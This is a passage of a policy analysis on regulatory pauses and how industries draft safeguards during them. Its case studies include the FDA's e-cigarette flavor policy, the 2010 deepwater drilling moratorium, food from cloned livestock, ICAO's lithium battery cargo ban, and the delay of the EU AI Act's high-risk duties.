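| High school students using e-cigarettes | 11.7% | 20.8% | 27.5% | 19.6% |
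| Middle school students using e-cigarettes | 3.3% | 4.9% | 10.5% | 4.7% |
| High school users who mainly used disposables | – | – | 2.4% | 26.5% |

Youth use kept rising after the firms submitted their plans, although nobody can say how high it would have gone without them. In 2019 the survey moved from paper to computers and added Juul to its examples of brands. These changes may have led more students to report use, so the researchers did not test the change from 2018 to 2019 for statistical significance. The FDA concluded that young people could still get the products "even after voluntary actions by some manufacturers."

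### The 2020 policy and the move to disposables

In a March 2019 draft, the FDA first proposed restricting how shops and websites sold flavored e-cigarettes. It then dropped this plan and decided to act on the products themselves. From 6 February 2020, it prioritized removing unauthorized flavored cartridge e-cigarettes, even if the maker had already applied for authorization. It excluded tobacco and menthol flavors from this priority so that adult smokers would still have something to switch to. For other e-cigarettes, it would consider whether the maker was doing enough to keep minors from buying them, using the measures the five firms had proposed in 2018 as criteria.

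A footnote to the definition of a cartridge excludes products such as self-contained disposables. Disposables were still illegal because, as UCSF (2020) pointed out, the policy was a non-binding statement of how the FDA planned to enforce the law, and every e-cigarette then on the market was there illegally. The FDA could act against a disposable at any time, and had said it would if the maker marketed it to minors. But being flavored did not by itself make a disposable an enforcement priority, as it did for a cartridge.

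The omission is odd given the FDA's reasons for choosing cartridges. It wrote that young people liked them because they were small, easy to hide, prefilled, and ready to use with no settings to change. A disposable e-cigarette can offer all of that. The FDA had evidence for its choice, since most young users named a cartridge brand as their usual one in 2019 and very few used disposables. But those figures showed what teenagers used while flavored cartridges were on sale, which is a poor guide to what they would use afterwards.

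The number of high school students who mainly used disposables rose from roughly 100,000 in 2019 to 790,000 in 2020. Total high school users fell from 4.11 million to 3.02 million over the same period, so the growth in disposables offset only part of the decline in other devices. Students' use of tobacco products as a whole also fell that year (Gentzke, Wang and colleagues, 2020, *Tobacco Product Use Among Middle and High School Students*), so they do not seem to have turned to cigarettes on a large scale. By 2021, disposables were the device young users reported most often (Cooper, Park-Lee and colleagues, 2022, *Notes from the Field*).

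The 2020 survey can't establish that the policy caused either the fall in use or the rise in disposables. Students answered it between 16 January and 16 March, when school closures cut it short, and the policy began on 6 February. Since the questions covered the previous 30 days, only students who answered after about 7 March were describing a period wholly under the policy.

Several other things had changed since the 2019 survey. Congress raised the minimum age for buying tobacco to 21 in December 2019. By the middle of that month, an outbreak of lung injuries among people who vaped, mostly products containing THC from cannabis, had hospitalized about 2,500 people and killed 54. Some states and cities had imposed their own restrictions on flavored e-cigarettes. The survey also uses a new sample each year, so it doesn't show whether the students using disposables in 2020 had used cartridges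 in 2019.

The policy probably pushed some young people toward disposables, especially after the survey ended, because it removed the flavors they liked from one type of device but not another. But disposables were evidently spreading before the policy could have had much effect. That makes the definition look worse, because the FDA was leaving out a product whose popularity was already growing fast.

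### How to detect leakage early

Before the pause begins, the regulator needs a count of the products it is leaving out so that it can compare later figures with it. It should watch for fast growth from a small base, particularly in products that offer buyers what the paused ones did. In 2020, fruit was the most common flavor among young users of flavored disposables, at 83%, compared with 66% among users of flavored cartridges.

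An annual survey is too slow to detect a shift in demand. Wang and colleagues published the 2020 results in September, seven months after the policy began. Sales data can arrive much sooner. The FDA's policy document cites a report of 15 October 2019 that used store sales up to 4 October. Such data don't show buyers' ages, so a regulator concerned about children would still need a survey, but it could run a small one as soon as sales jumped.

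Complaints can come even sooner. The FDA noticed the increase in late 2017, although that year's survey showed youth use steady at 11.7%. Public comments can also contain useful predictions. Before the 2020 policy, several commenters warned the FDA that removing other flavors would make menthol more popular. In the next survey, 44.5% of young people who used flavored cartridges reported using menthol.

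Official categories can make a new product hard to track. Cooper and colleagues warned that their 2022 survey might have underestimated use of one e-cigarette brand, Hyde. Until 2020, the CPSC's injury database had one code for unpowered scooters and another for powered scooters and skateboards, and hospital records often said only "scooter". CPSC staff followed up 31 such unspecified cases from 2024 and found that 16 involved electric scooters. To track buyers switching from one product to another, a regulator needs separate codes for both products before the switching starts, and a way to add new brands and designs as they appear.

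The ages of injured e-bike riders suggest that growth in a neighboring product isn't always leakage from the paused one. The regulator can check this most directly by asking new buyers what they used before. Where that isn't possible, it can compare the ages of the two products' buyers, or see whether the neighboring product is growing just as fast where the pause doesn't apply.

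## Why firms write safeguards during a pause

Defining the paused product class well stops firms from selling close substitutes, but it doesn't by itself give them a reason to write safety rules. A firm can instead wait for a rival to write them, sue the regulator, lobby to end the pause, or invest in something else. Its choice depends mostly on how much each month of delay costs it and how good a draft must be for the regulator to accept it.

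### Penalty defaults

Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner coined the term "penalty default" in a 1989 article about contracts. No contract covers everything, so the law fills the gaps with default rules. Ayres and Gertner noticed that some of these rules are not the terms most people would have chosen. Their main example was *Hadley v Baxendale*, an 1854 English case. A miller sued a carrier for the profits he lost while he waited for a late crankshaft, and the court refused to award them because the carrier had not known how much he could lose. The rule is harsh on a miller who stands to lose an unusual amount, but he can avoid it by telling the carrier about the risk before they agree on terms. A kinder rule would let him keep quiet and leave the carrier with the loss.

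In *Information-Forcing Environmental Regulation*, Karkkainen (2006) applied the idea to regulators. In his version, a harsh rule applies unless the firm offers an alternative that the regulator approves. To win approval, the firm has to disclose what it knows and sometimes find out things nobody knows yet.

His model case is California's Proposition 65, which voters passed in 1986. It requires businesses to warn anyone they expose to listed chemicals that cause cancer or reproductive harm, unless they can show that the risk is insignificant. The law does not define an adequate warning. A polluter that guesses wrong faces penalties of up to $2,500 a day for each violation, and any citizen can sue. But a state agency may set a numerical limit for a chemical, and a firm that stays below it is safe from liability. Companies that would normally have kept toxicity data to themselves therefore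 helped the state set nearly 300 limits. David Roe, who co-wrote the measure, credits it with an 85% fall in airborne carcinogens in California from 1988 to 1997, compared with 50% nationally. Other laws and disclosure rules were also reducing emissions in those years, so Proposition 65 probably accounts for only part of the fall.

Firms are more likely to draft safeguards when they believe the harsh rule will apply to them, as the Endangered Species Act shows. The act forbids harming a listed animal, which can include destroying its habitat. Since 1982 landowners have been able to get an exemption by submitting a conservation plan, but for years few did. Plans were expensive, approval was uncertain, and enforcement was so patchy that it was often cheaper to build quietly and risk being caught. Then the Clinton administration used the listing of a songbird, the California gnatcatcher, to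 threaten development across much of southern California. Landowners, developers and local governments soon negotiated regional plans under the same exemption, and by September 2001 more than 360 plans covered 30 million acres nationwide. A pause that firms can easily evade is likewise likely to produce few draft safeguards.

Some of the Californian landowners thought the negotiations looked like extortion, and Karkkainen concedes that the line between the two is a fine one.

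A pause is a penalty default with two complications. Ideally, for Karkkainen, the regulator would accept only an alternative that protects the environment at least as well as the harsh default. No draft of safeguards can pass that test, because a product nobody can buy does almost no harm. The regulator therefore has to decide how much risk to accept in return for having the product, and the theory of penalty defaults provides no standard for that decision.

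A pause also encourages firms to share information selectively. A firm gains by sharing test results that would shorten the pause and by withholding, or never producing, results that would lengthen it. Wagner (2004) argues that when the stakes are high, firms resist producing evidence of harms they may be causing and spend money to discredit public research. Proposition 65 partly avoids this problem by making the business prove that the risk is insignificant. A pause does the same only if firms must supply specified evidence to have it lifted.

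### Models of voluntary agreements under threat

Economists have modeled a situation similar to a pause, in which firms restrain themselves so that the government won't impose something worse. Unlike in a pause, the product stays on sale while the firms decide whether to do so, as flavored e-cigarettes did when the FDA demanded plans from their makers in 2018.

Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, considered a regulator and a polluter that can either agree on a level of pollution control or leave the matter to the legislature, which might not act. A voluntary agreement can be cheaper for both sides because it gives the firm more freedom in how to comply and saves administrative costs. They found that with a single firm, there is always some agreement that benefits both sides. But if legislation is unlikely, the firm will agree only to a little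 pollution control, and the regulator may accept because the alternative is probably nothing. As legislation becomes more likely, the agreed level generally rises and can reach the level that would be best for society, though this isn't guaranteed. With several firms, each may hope that the others will satisfy the regulator, which makes an agreement less likely.

That model takes the probability of legislation as given. *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats* instead treats it as the result of a lobbying contest between environmental and polluter groups. The paper still finds that an agreement emerges and improves on the quota the legislature would have imposed.

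Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (1998), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, looked at firms that act before anyone negotiates with them. Their model has three stages:

1. Identical firms choose how much pollution to cut voluntarily, and cannot go back on it.
2. Consumers see the cuts and decide whether to organize and lobby for stricter rules. Organizing costs them money, while firms are assumed to organize for free. If the consumers do lobby, firms lobby against them, and the outcome determines the rules.
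3. The firms produce and compete in the market.

Firms cut pollution in the first stage if that will keep consumers from organizing in the second. This happens only when the cost of organizing is in a middle range. If it is very high, consumers will never organize and the firms can safely do nothing. If it is very low, no cut the firms could afford would stop consumers from organizing. When firms do cut voluntarily, both sides end up better off than if they had fought, because they save the cost of lobbying. That result assumes that one side's lobbying has little effect on how much influence the other side's next dollar buys.

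As evidence, Maxwell and his co-authors used data on American releases of 17 toxic chemicals that were unregulated at the time. Releases fell by 40% from 1987 to 1992, and they were lower in states where more people belonged to conservation groups, which the researchers used as a measure of the threat of regulation. They accounted statistically for the possibility that pollution might drive people to join such groups. But the federal government also began publishing figures on releases in 1987, and some firms may have cut their releases out of embarrassment or because the figures revealed waste.

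A pause shifts the need to act from consumers to firms. In the model of Maxwell and colleagues, the product is on sale unless consumers make the effort to organize, so a firm needs to offer only enough to keep them from doing so. During a pause, the product stays off the market unless the firms act, and they lose sales every month they don't. In Segerson and Miceli's terms, the threat has already been carried out. Their result suggests that firms will then offer more than they would under an uncertain threat, provided the regulator can hold out as long as they can.

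### A worked example

In an example with invented figures, a firm can adopt safeguards for $60 million. The government threatens a rule that would cost the firm $200 million, but the firm thinks there is only a 20% chance that the rule will pass. Avoiding the threat is therefore worth 20% of $200 million, or $40 million. That is less than the safeguards cost, so the firm does nothing. It would act only if it put the chance above 30%.

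Now suppose the regulator pauses the product instead, which costs the firm 15 million a month. The firm expects a good draft to end the pause eight months sooner, saving it 120 million. It therefore writes the draft and, after paying the 60 million drafting cost, comes out 60 million ahead. Drafting would be worthwhile as long as it shortened the pause by more than four months.

A smaller rival loses only 3 million a month, so the same eight months are worth 24 million to it. That is less than the 60 million the safeguards would cost, so it stays out of the drafting.

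The first calculation assumes that the firm must take the whole 60 million package or nothing. If it could choose a smaller one, it would offer safeguards costing up to 40 million to remove the 20% threat, and a regulator with little hope of passing the rule might accept. This is Segerson and Miceli's weak agreement. The pause, by contrast, makes the firm willing to spend up to 120 million. But that figure depends on the firm's estimate of how much time it can save. If it believes that the regulator will keep the product off the market whatever the firm writes, no draft is worth anything to it.

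### Strong drafts and weak ones

The example so far assumes that the regulator accepts any draft the firm writes. In practice, the firm also chooses how strong a draft to write, and the regulator may accept a cheap one. Suppose that a strong draft costs 100 million, including the safeguards themselves, and has a 90% chance of acceptance. A weak draft costs 30 million and has a 30% chance under strict review or a 50% chance under lax review. Acceptance saves the firm 120 million, as before, and rejection saves it nothing.

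| | Cost (millions) | Chance of acceptance | Expected saving (millions) | Net gain (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong draft | 100 | 90% | 108 | 8 |
| Weak draft, strict review | 30 | 30% | 36 | 6 |
| Weak draft, lax review | 30 | 50% | 60 | 30 |

Under strict review, the firm does only slightly better by writing the strong draft, and it would switch to the weak one if that draft's chance of acceptance rose above about 32%. Even if the strong draft were certain to be accepted, its net gain would rise only to 20 million, less than the weak draft earns under lax review. A longer or more painful pause would strengthen the incentive to write the strong draft, because the extra 60 percentage points of acceptance would be worth more. A slightly more demanding reviewer would also strengthen it, with much less burden on everyone else.

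The firm's choice also depends on when it pays. The table assumes that the firm spends all the money before it learns the result. If most of the cost is in carrying out the safeguards, and the firm pays only after acceptance, the strong draft is worth 90% of 20 million, or 18 million. The weak one is worth 30% of 90 million, or 27 million, so it is the better choice for the firm even under strict review. A regulator that wants the strong draft would do better to make firms build and test the safeguards before it decides.

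Being able to resubmit after a rejection also gives the firm a reason to start with a weak draft. Suppose the firm again pays in advance, can improve a rejected weak draft for another 70 million, and is delayed one month by the rejection. Under strict review, starting with a weak draft and improving it if necessary is then worth about 23 million, nearly three times as much as starting with a strong one. Regulators can hardly refuse to read a second draft, so they may have to discourage weak first drafts in some other way, such as by setting a fixed interval before the firm can resubmit.

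A weak draft can also reduce the pressure on the regulator to ask for more. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* reports that, in experiments, fairly modest voluntary programs made American voters, activists and government officials less inclined to seek strict environmental rules. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined.

A trade association's draft has that feature, so the result in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* gives some reason to worry when an industry unites behind a modest text.

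A firm may also hold back because regulators can use a good draft against it. Lyon and Maxwell (2016), in *Self-Regulation and Regulatory Discretion*, call self-regulation a double-edged sword. It may head off legislation, but if it doesn't, regulators may demand more from the firms that have shown they can do more. During a pause, a firm that demonstrates an expensive safeguard may raise the standard it has to meet before regulators lift the pause.

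### Free-riders and firms that gain from delay

If one accepted draft ends the pause for everyone, the small rival in the example gains 24 million without paying for a draft. The large firm still writes one because its own gain covers the cost. *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2003) uses the example of a threatened pollution tax to show that this can happen more generally.

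In the simplest case, two identical firms each emit 10 units and earn $100. The regulator wants to cut total emissions from 20 units to 16, and will otherwise impose a tax that leaves each firm with $64. If the firms share the cut equally, each earns $96. If one firm makes the whole cut, it earns $84 and the other still earns $100. So one firm makes the whole cut, since $84 is better than $64, and the other does nothing, since $100 is better than $96. The regulator gets its 16 units, but the firms earn $184 in total instead of the $192 they would have earned by sharing the cut.

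The stricter the target, the less a regulator can expect a single firm to provide safeguards voluntarily. At a target of 12 units, a lone volunteer earns $36, the same as under the tax, so both firms may choose not to act. Extending the same formula to a target of 10 units gives the volunteer nothing, compared with $25 under the tax, so neither firm would act.

Pooling the cost can solve this. If the safeguards in the worked example cost 130 million, neither firm would pay for them alone, but together the two would save 144 million and could split the bill. This is a good reason to have a trade association or consortium draft the safeguards. Maxwell and colleagues argue on similar grounds that antitrust law should let firms coordinate on voluntary pollution cuts. But a joint draft needs the consent of firms that want different things. In *A Bargaining Model of Voluntary Environmental Agreements*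 (Manzini 2000), the firm with the most aggressive attitude toward environmental control essentially determines the result. If the same holds during a pause, the member that loses least from delay may have the most influence over the text, because it can hold out longest.

The regulator can also lift the pause only for firms that adopt the safeguards or help pay for them. This prevents free-riding, but it gives the owner of the safeguards power over the other firms. The large firm could charge its rival almost 24 million for access, or refuse to sell it.

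Some firms want the pause to continue. Suppose that an established company loses 3 million a month on its own paused product but earns an extra 5 million on an older product because newcomers can't compete with it. It gains 2 million from every month of delay. Without openly opposing the safeguards, it can join the drafting body and ask for another round of tests, or support safeguards that only a large company can afford. Lyon notes in *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* that using the state's power to raise rivals' costs is a more familiar business strategy than volunteering to raise one's own. Before it relies on a drafting body, a regulator should find out what each member earns from products that the pause leaves on sale.

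### The 2010 deepwater drilling moratorium

On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling a well for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, killed eleven workers. Oil poured from the seabed for 87 days, largely because nobody had equipment ready to stop a blowout a mile underwater. In late May the Interior Department, which regulates offshore drilling, suspended the drilling of new wells in more than 500 feet of water for six months. The order halted work on 33 rigs but allowed wells already producing oil to continue.

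That exemption spared the large oil companies much of the cost, since their existing Gulf wells went on earning money. The firms that supplied ships, crews and equipment for new wells had no such income, and one of them, Hornbeck Offshore Services, led the court challenge. On 22 June Judge Martin Feldman in New Orleans blocked the moratorium. He found that the department had not explained why a failure on one rig justified stopping every rig in deep water. The firms that a pause hurts most cannot always write the safeguards. Hornbeck could do little to design a system for containing blowouts, so a lawsuit was its most promising way to end the pause.

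On 12 July Interior Secretary Ken Salazar replaced the order with a new one, to run until 30 November at the latest. The new order defined the rigs it covered by their drilling equipment instead of water depth, but they were largely the same rigs. It also gave fuller reasons for the pause: doubts about drilling safety, the lack of any proven way to contain a deepwater blowout, and a shortage of spill-response equipment while the BP spill continued. The industry now had a rough idea of what it would have to fix, but no precise condition for lifting the pause.

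Nine days later ExxonMobil, Chevron, ConocoPhillips and Shell announced the Marine Well Containment Company, a nonprofit with an initial commitment of $1 billion. It would keep equipment ready to cap a blown-out well or carry the oil to ships on the surface, with a planned capacity of 100,000 barrels a day in water up to 10,000 feet deep. Meanwhile Helix Energy Solutions, a contractor whose vessels had worked on the BP spill, offered a rival system built around those vessels, and a group of smaller oil producers signed up.

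The department formally lifted the moratorium on 12 October, seven weeks early, but the first permit for the kind of well it had suspended came on 28 February 2011. On 8 November, the department told operators that they would have to show they had access to equipment for containing a blowout. The Marine Well Containment Company declared its interim system ready on 17 February. On the same day, Judge Feldman ordered the department to decide on five delayed permit applications within 30 days, so the equipment may not have been the only reason that permits resumed. The first permit went to Noble Energy, which had arranged to use the Helix system.

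The four large companies behaved much like the large firm in the worked example. BP had been renting the Deepwater Horizon for about half a million dollars a day, or 15 million a month. At that rate 33 idle rigs would cost their customers about $500 million a month, so the $1 billion commitment was equal to roughly two months' rent. (The true cost of idle rigs was probably lower, because some companies negotiated reduced rates or tried to get out of their contracts.)

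Whether the moratorium caused the investment is less clear. BP agreed in June to set aside $20 billion for claims from the spill, which gave every other company a strong reason to want containment equipment whether or not it could drill that summer. Congress was also considering stricter liability. The nine days after the second order were too few to plan a billion-dollar system, so the companies must have begun before it, though possibly after the first. The moratorium and the permit conditions that followed more clearly explain why smaller producers also paid for containment. Each operator had to show that it had access to a system, so none could rely on its neighbors' contributions. Because there were two systems, the four large companies could not decide alone who returned to the Gulf.

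The industry's main contribution dealt with what happens after a blowout, while the government wrote most of the rules for preventing one. In June the department required chief executives to certify that their companies' operations complied with the regulations, and required operators to estimate the worst spill a planned well could cause. In October it issued two broader rules. One required a professional engineer to certify plans for lining and cementing a well, and an independent party to verify that the blowout preventer, the stack of valves meant to seal a well in an emergency, could cut through the drill pipe in use. The other required every operator to have a safety management program.

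The industry still had considerable influence on these rules. The safety management rule required a practice that the American Petroleum Institute, the main oil trade association, had first published in 1993, and the drilling rule adopted the institute's guidance on cementing. Industry task forces had also sent the department recommendations in May. But most of this text predated the moratorium, so it is poor evidence that a pause makes firms write better rules. The containment systems are better evidence, though of the safeguards they also interfered least with how the companies drilled.

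Joseph Mason, an economist at Louisiana State University, predicted in a study for an industry-backed group that a six-month drilling moratorium would eliminate about 8,000 jobs in the Gulf states and reduce their economic output by $2.1 billion. In September 2010 a federal interagency report estimated a temporary loss of 8,000 to 12,000 jobs and a $1.8 billion fall in drilling spending. It found that many rig owners had kept their workers because they expected to drill again soon.

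Both studies relied largely on forecasts. Looking back in 2014, the Harvard economist Joseph Aldy found that employment and wages in Louisiana's most oil-dependent parishes had risen relative to places that neither the spill nor the moratorium affected. Cleanup spending probably offset some of the losses, so his result doesn't show that the moratorium cost little. A rise in local employment also didn't help a company paying for an idle rig. None of these estimates includes the delay in issuing permits after October as a separate cost, or the value of avoiding spills that better safeguards might prevent.

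## How an industry drafts its safeguards

Once firms decide to write safeguards, they have to choose who will draft them. A single company can finish in weeks, while one committee took more than eight years to write a 31-page standard for packaging lithium-ion batteries. The choice also affects what the safeguards require and which firms can use them.

### Choosing a drafting body

A single firm drafts safeguards fastest because it needs nobody else's agreement and already has its own test results. But it is likely to write rules that its own product meets, and its rivals have to copy its methods. This matters less if only one or two firms sell the product, or if the regulator can lift the pause for each firm separately.

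A trade association can speak for most of an industry and can discipline its members afterwards, as DAXA did with Bithumb. The Frontier Model Forum, which large AI developers set up to work on safety, is one example. Such associations depend on their members' fees, so they will rarely propose anything a large member strongly opposes. Firms outside the association have no say.

Firms form a consortium to pay jointly for something specific. This suits safeguards that consist of equipment or research, such as the oil companies' system for capping a blown-out well. A consortium seems less suited to writing rules that others must follow, because members who have paid for equipment have an incentive to make it a requirement for everyone.

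A standards committee also brings in customers, test laboratories and often regulators, and its voting rules are meant to stop any one group from dominating. Regulators can cite the finished standard in their own rules. The main drawback is that the process is slow. Members' employers usually pay for their work and travel, so large companies can send more people. Many standards organizations also sell their documents, so people who need to read a safety rule may not have access to it.

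### The competition-law risk

Rivals who meet to write safety rules can end up agreeing on things that competition law requires them to decide separately. A heat test for battery packages is a safety requirement, but firms that agree on terms of sale, such as a minimum price or a shared launch date, can face fines and damages claims. Some rules involve both safety and terms of sale. DAXA's cap on lending fees, for example, protects borrowers but is also an agreement among rivals about price.

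A regulator's approval may not protect the firms from antitrust liability. In 1940 the US Supreme Court ruled against oil companies that had bought up surplus gasoline to support its price, and said that tacit approval from officials would not have given them immunity. An agreement among rivals to hold back a product is also risky, because it restricts supply. The firms don't need such an agreement if the regulator orders the pause, but if it only requests one, each firm should decide separately whether to comply.

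Firms can also use a safety standard to shut out a competitor. In 1980 the National Fire Protection Association, whose electrical code many American states and cities adopt as law, voted on whether to allow plastic conduit for electrical wiring. Makers of steel conduit and their allies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against it, and the proposal lost 394 to 390. The steel makers later argued that recruiting these voters was a form of lobbying, which is exempt from antitrust law. In *Allied Tube v Indian Head* (1988) the Supreme Court disagreed, partly because people with a financial interest in the outcome had been free to vote on it.

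The usual protections are mostly procedural. The drafting body lets any affected firm take part, publishes its agendas and minutes, and has a lawyer present to stop any talk of prices, customers or launch dates. If members need to pool confidential data, such as accident rates, a neutral third party collects the figures and shares only the totals. The body also writes the safeguards in terms of what a product must achieve and avoids requiring a design that one member owns.

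A 2004 American law spares a standards organization triple damages if it notifies the government of its work, but the law doesn't protect the firms on its committees. If the safeguards must include a term of sale, such as a maximum loan size, the firms are safest supplying evidence and letting the regulator set that term.

### Food from cloned livestock

An industry's draft may matter very little if the regulator is waiting for something else. In 2001 cloning looked likely to become a business because it could help farmers improve their herds. The FDA's *Animal Cloning* recounts that the agency asked producers and researchers to keep food from clones and their offspring out of the food supply. According to an archived FDA page, the request was voluntary and would last until the agency's veterinary center could evaluate the issue further.

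The FDA did that evaluation itself. Its scientists spent more than five years reviewing hundreds of published reports and other data. In December 2006 the agency published a draft risk assessment, risk management plan and guidance for industry. It revised them in response to public comments and new information, according to the FDA's *Animal Cloning Risk Assessment; Risk Management Plan; Guidance for Industry; Availability* (2008), and published the final versions in January 2008. In them, the agency concluded that meat and milk from cloned cows, pigs and goats, and from the offspring of any clone, were as safe as the food people already ate.

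The cloning firms introduced their own safeguard late, in December 2007. ViaGen and Trans Ova Genetics, which the biotechnology trade association BIO (2008) called the two leading companies, set up a registry that allowed food companies to identify clones. BIO presented the registry as a way to bring the products to market gradually.

The end of the FDA's request depended on the risk assessment, and the registry had no visible effect on that assessment. The agency had already reached its view on safety in the 2006 draft, a year before the registry existed. Food Processing reported that the agency's final decision required no labels or other measures. A registry couldn't have changed the safety finding, because it shows which animals are clones but contains no information about their meat. It was more useful to a food company that wanted to avoid clones whatever the FDA decided.

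A registry may have mattered more to the US Department of Agriculture (USDA). In January 2008 the department accepted the FDA's finding but asked the firms to keep clones off the market for an unspecified transition period, according to IDFA's *USDA Backs Findings, but Urges Companies to Continue Moratorium for Now* (2008). The USDA wanted clones to enter the market smoothly, a commercial aim that a registry could serve. It didn't say what would end the period. The request didn't cover the clones' offspring, as the Congressional Research Service (2009) noted. That probably spared the firms most of the cost, since few farmers would slaughter an expensive clone for beef when they could breed from it.

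The Senate's version of the farm bill would have lengthened the pause by delaying the FDA's final assessment and keeping the products off the market until the government completed new studies of their safety and their effect on trade. The enacted law dropped this condition, which the firms could have done little to satisfy. Throughout, their best way to shorten the pause was probably to give government scientists better data.

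### Lithium batteries on passenger aircraft

In aviation, by contrast, the regulator gave the central technical question to an industry committee. A damaged or overheated lithium-ion cell can go into thermal runaway, heating itself until it burns or bursts, and can set off the cells around it. Investigators linked batteries to the fire on a UPS cargo plane that crashed near Dubai in 2010.

In October 2015 a panel of dangerous-goods experts at the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air travel, considered banning these batteries as cargo on passenger aircraft until a packaging standard was in use. Aircraft makers supported the ban in a paper to ICAO, citing slow progress on the standard. The panel rejected the ban, but ICAO's Air Navigation Commission recommended it anyway. Battery makers called that "an unprecedented departure from ICAO's procedures", according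 to the Flight Safety Foundation. The interim ban began on 1 April 2016, and ICAO (2016) expected the standard by 2018.

The ban covers batteries shipped by themselves. Batteries packed with or inside equipment, such as phones and laptops, can still fly on passenger aircraft. Cargo planes can carry batteries shipped by themselves, normally at no more than 30% of full charge.

ICAO asked SAE International, an engineering standards organization, to write the standard, and SAE formed its G-27 committee early in 2016. ICAO's brief described the results required if a cell failed: no dangerous flames or fragments could leave the package, its surface could not get hot enough to ignite neighboring packages, and the escaping gas could not cause an explosion that damaged the cargo hold. A shipper could meet these conditions with a stronger box, a lower charge or a safer cell.

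The brief left open how ICAO would use the result. In 2020 the committee was still asking how regulators and airlines could be confident that a package had passed, according to ICAO's *Lithium Battery Package Performance Standard* (2020). ICAO's *Report of the Dangerous Goods Panel Working Group on Energy Storage Devices* (2025) lists packaging as one condition for lifting the ban, along with standards and guidance to help airlines assess the risks of their cargo.

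About 20 people wrote the early drafts, including pilots, regulators, airlines, fire specialists, test laboratories, and makers of batteries and packaging. They sent each draft to a committee of more than 160, about 50 of whom could vote (Ferguson, Chanson and Bucciere, 2017, *Status of SAE G-27 Lithium Battery Packaging Performance Committee*). The committee had a co-chair from each side of the 2015 argument, Doug Ferguson of Boeing and Claude Chanson of RECHARGE, a European battery association.

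The committee had to invent a test and then show that it worked. In the test, a laboratory puts the package in a sealed box and heats one cell until it goes into thermal runaway. A spark source runs throughout, so any dangerous build-up of gas will ignite. After turning off the heater, the laboratory watches for flames, fragments and excessive heat for five hours.

By June 2023 the committee had validated the basic test only for cylindrical cells. It had data on flat cells from one laboratory and still needed to validate the tests for lithium metal batteries and oversized packages, according to Ferguson's 2023 status report.

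Each committee ballot lasted 28 days. Anyone who voted no had to settle the objection with the document's author, and the committee also had to consider comments from members without a vote. In 2017 the chairs hoped to publish the standard in 2018, a timeline they called "optimistic", but the first ballot did not take place until August 2020. By mid-2023 the committee had held two more ballots and a poll on reducing the standard's scope.

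### What the committee disputed

Members argued at length over the pass mark because they couldn't agree on what counted as a harmless flame or particle. They eventually allowed laboratories either to require no visible flame or fragments, or to hang cheesecloth next to the package and see whether it caught fire. They also argued about cells that did not go into thermal runaway when heated to 200°C, and did not reach a verbal agreement on those until March 2023.

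The hardest dispute was about fires that start elsewhere in the hold. A package that can confine a fire in one cell may not protect its contents from burning cargo next to it. Some members thought the package had to withstand such a fire, while others preferred fire-resistant covers or spreading the batteries around the hold. They also disagreed about how likely such a fire was. By 2019 the chairs were proposing to move the problem into separate documents, according to Ferguson, Chanson and Bucciere's status report from that year. The 2015 paper that proposed the bar to ICAO included a request for protection against external fires, so this change would leave out part of what the bar's supporters wanted.

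The committee finally approved a narrow standard in June 2024, and SAE International published it on 8 October as *Performance-Based Package Standard for Lithium-Ion Cylindrical Cells as Cargo on Aircraft* (2024). It covers cylindrical cells up to about 21 millimeters wide and 70 millimeters long, a common type in power tools and e-bikes.

In *Implementation of the SAE Performance-Based Packaging Standard for Lithium Batteries* (Pfund, 2024), Duane Pfund, the American member of ICAO's dangerous-goods panel, listed several weaknesses in the standard. Laboratories may heat the cell by 5 to 20 degrees a minute, which could give inconsistent results, and nobody had established whether two laboratories would reach the same verdict on the same package. Pfund still considered the standard an improvement, because national authorities had previously had no common test for deciding whether to allow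 a shipment at a higher charge.

The panel's working group agreed in October 2024 that the standard might help with such approvals but did not think it justified lifting the ban. Even the committee had approved the standard on the understanding that it wasn't ready for use in regulation, according to ICAO's *Report of the Dangerous Goods Panel (DGP) Working Group Meeting (DGP-WG/24)* (2025). Some of the experts hadn't read it because SAE would not let the panel share copies. SAE suggested that regulators buy it or get it through their governments. ICAO could have avoided this by securing the right to circulate the text when it commissioned the work.

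The bar remains in force more than ten years after it began. ICAO's *Detailed Agenda* (2025) for the panel's October 2025 meeting lists no paper on the packaging standard, and no recommendation in ICAO's *Supplement No. 1* (2026) proposes lifting the bar. *Lithium Battery Air Transport*, a 2026 guide from the training company Hazmat University, says the same prohibition now applies to sodium-ion batteries. Governments can approve exceptions, and each decides what precautions to require.

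Much of the delay came from real technical problems, and a faster committee might have produced a worse test. But few members seem to have had an urgent need to finish. Battery makers could use cargo planes and ships, and the ban didn't affect most travelers' devices. Pilots and aircraft makers already had the protection they wanted. The ban probably hurt most in places served only by passenger aircraft, and shippers there would have had little influence on a committee of 200 people.

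### The EU AI Act

EU legislators postponed the AI Act's duties on "high-risk" AI systems, such as systems that employers use to screen job applicants, because the technical standards were late. The Act states the duties in general terms, and the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing standards that explain how to meet them. Once the EU has formally recognized these standards, a firm that follows them can presume that it complies with the duties they cover.

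The duties for stand-alone AI systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026. CEN and CENELEC had aimed to deliver the standards in 2025 but missed their targets, according to AI CERTs, a certification company. In 2026 the EU moved the start to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. One reason was to ensure companies had the standards and guidelines before the duties began, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*.

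That is a reasonable argument for delay. Without standards, a company has to guess what a general duty requires, and a small firm can't easily pay for lawyers and testing to cover every possible reading. But the AI systems remain on sale during the delay, and people who apply for jobs or loans go without the protection the law was supposed to provide. Systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt unless their makers substantially modify them, according to AlgeriaTech. The postponement therefore gives firms another 16 months to launch stand-alone systems that may never have to comply.

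### Who gains from slow drafting

The large firm in the earlier worked example loses $15 million for each month a pause keeps its product off the market, so a six-month delay in drafting costs it $90 million. If its product were already on sale, and a new rule costing it $2 million a month were due to start when the standard was ready, the same delay would save it $12 million. Its engineers might raise the same objections on the same kind of committee in both cases, but in the second the firm has no reason to hurry them.

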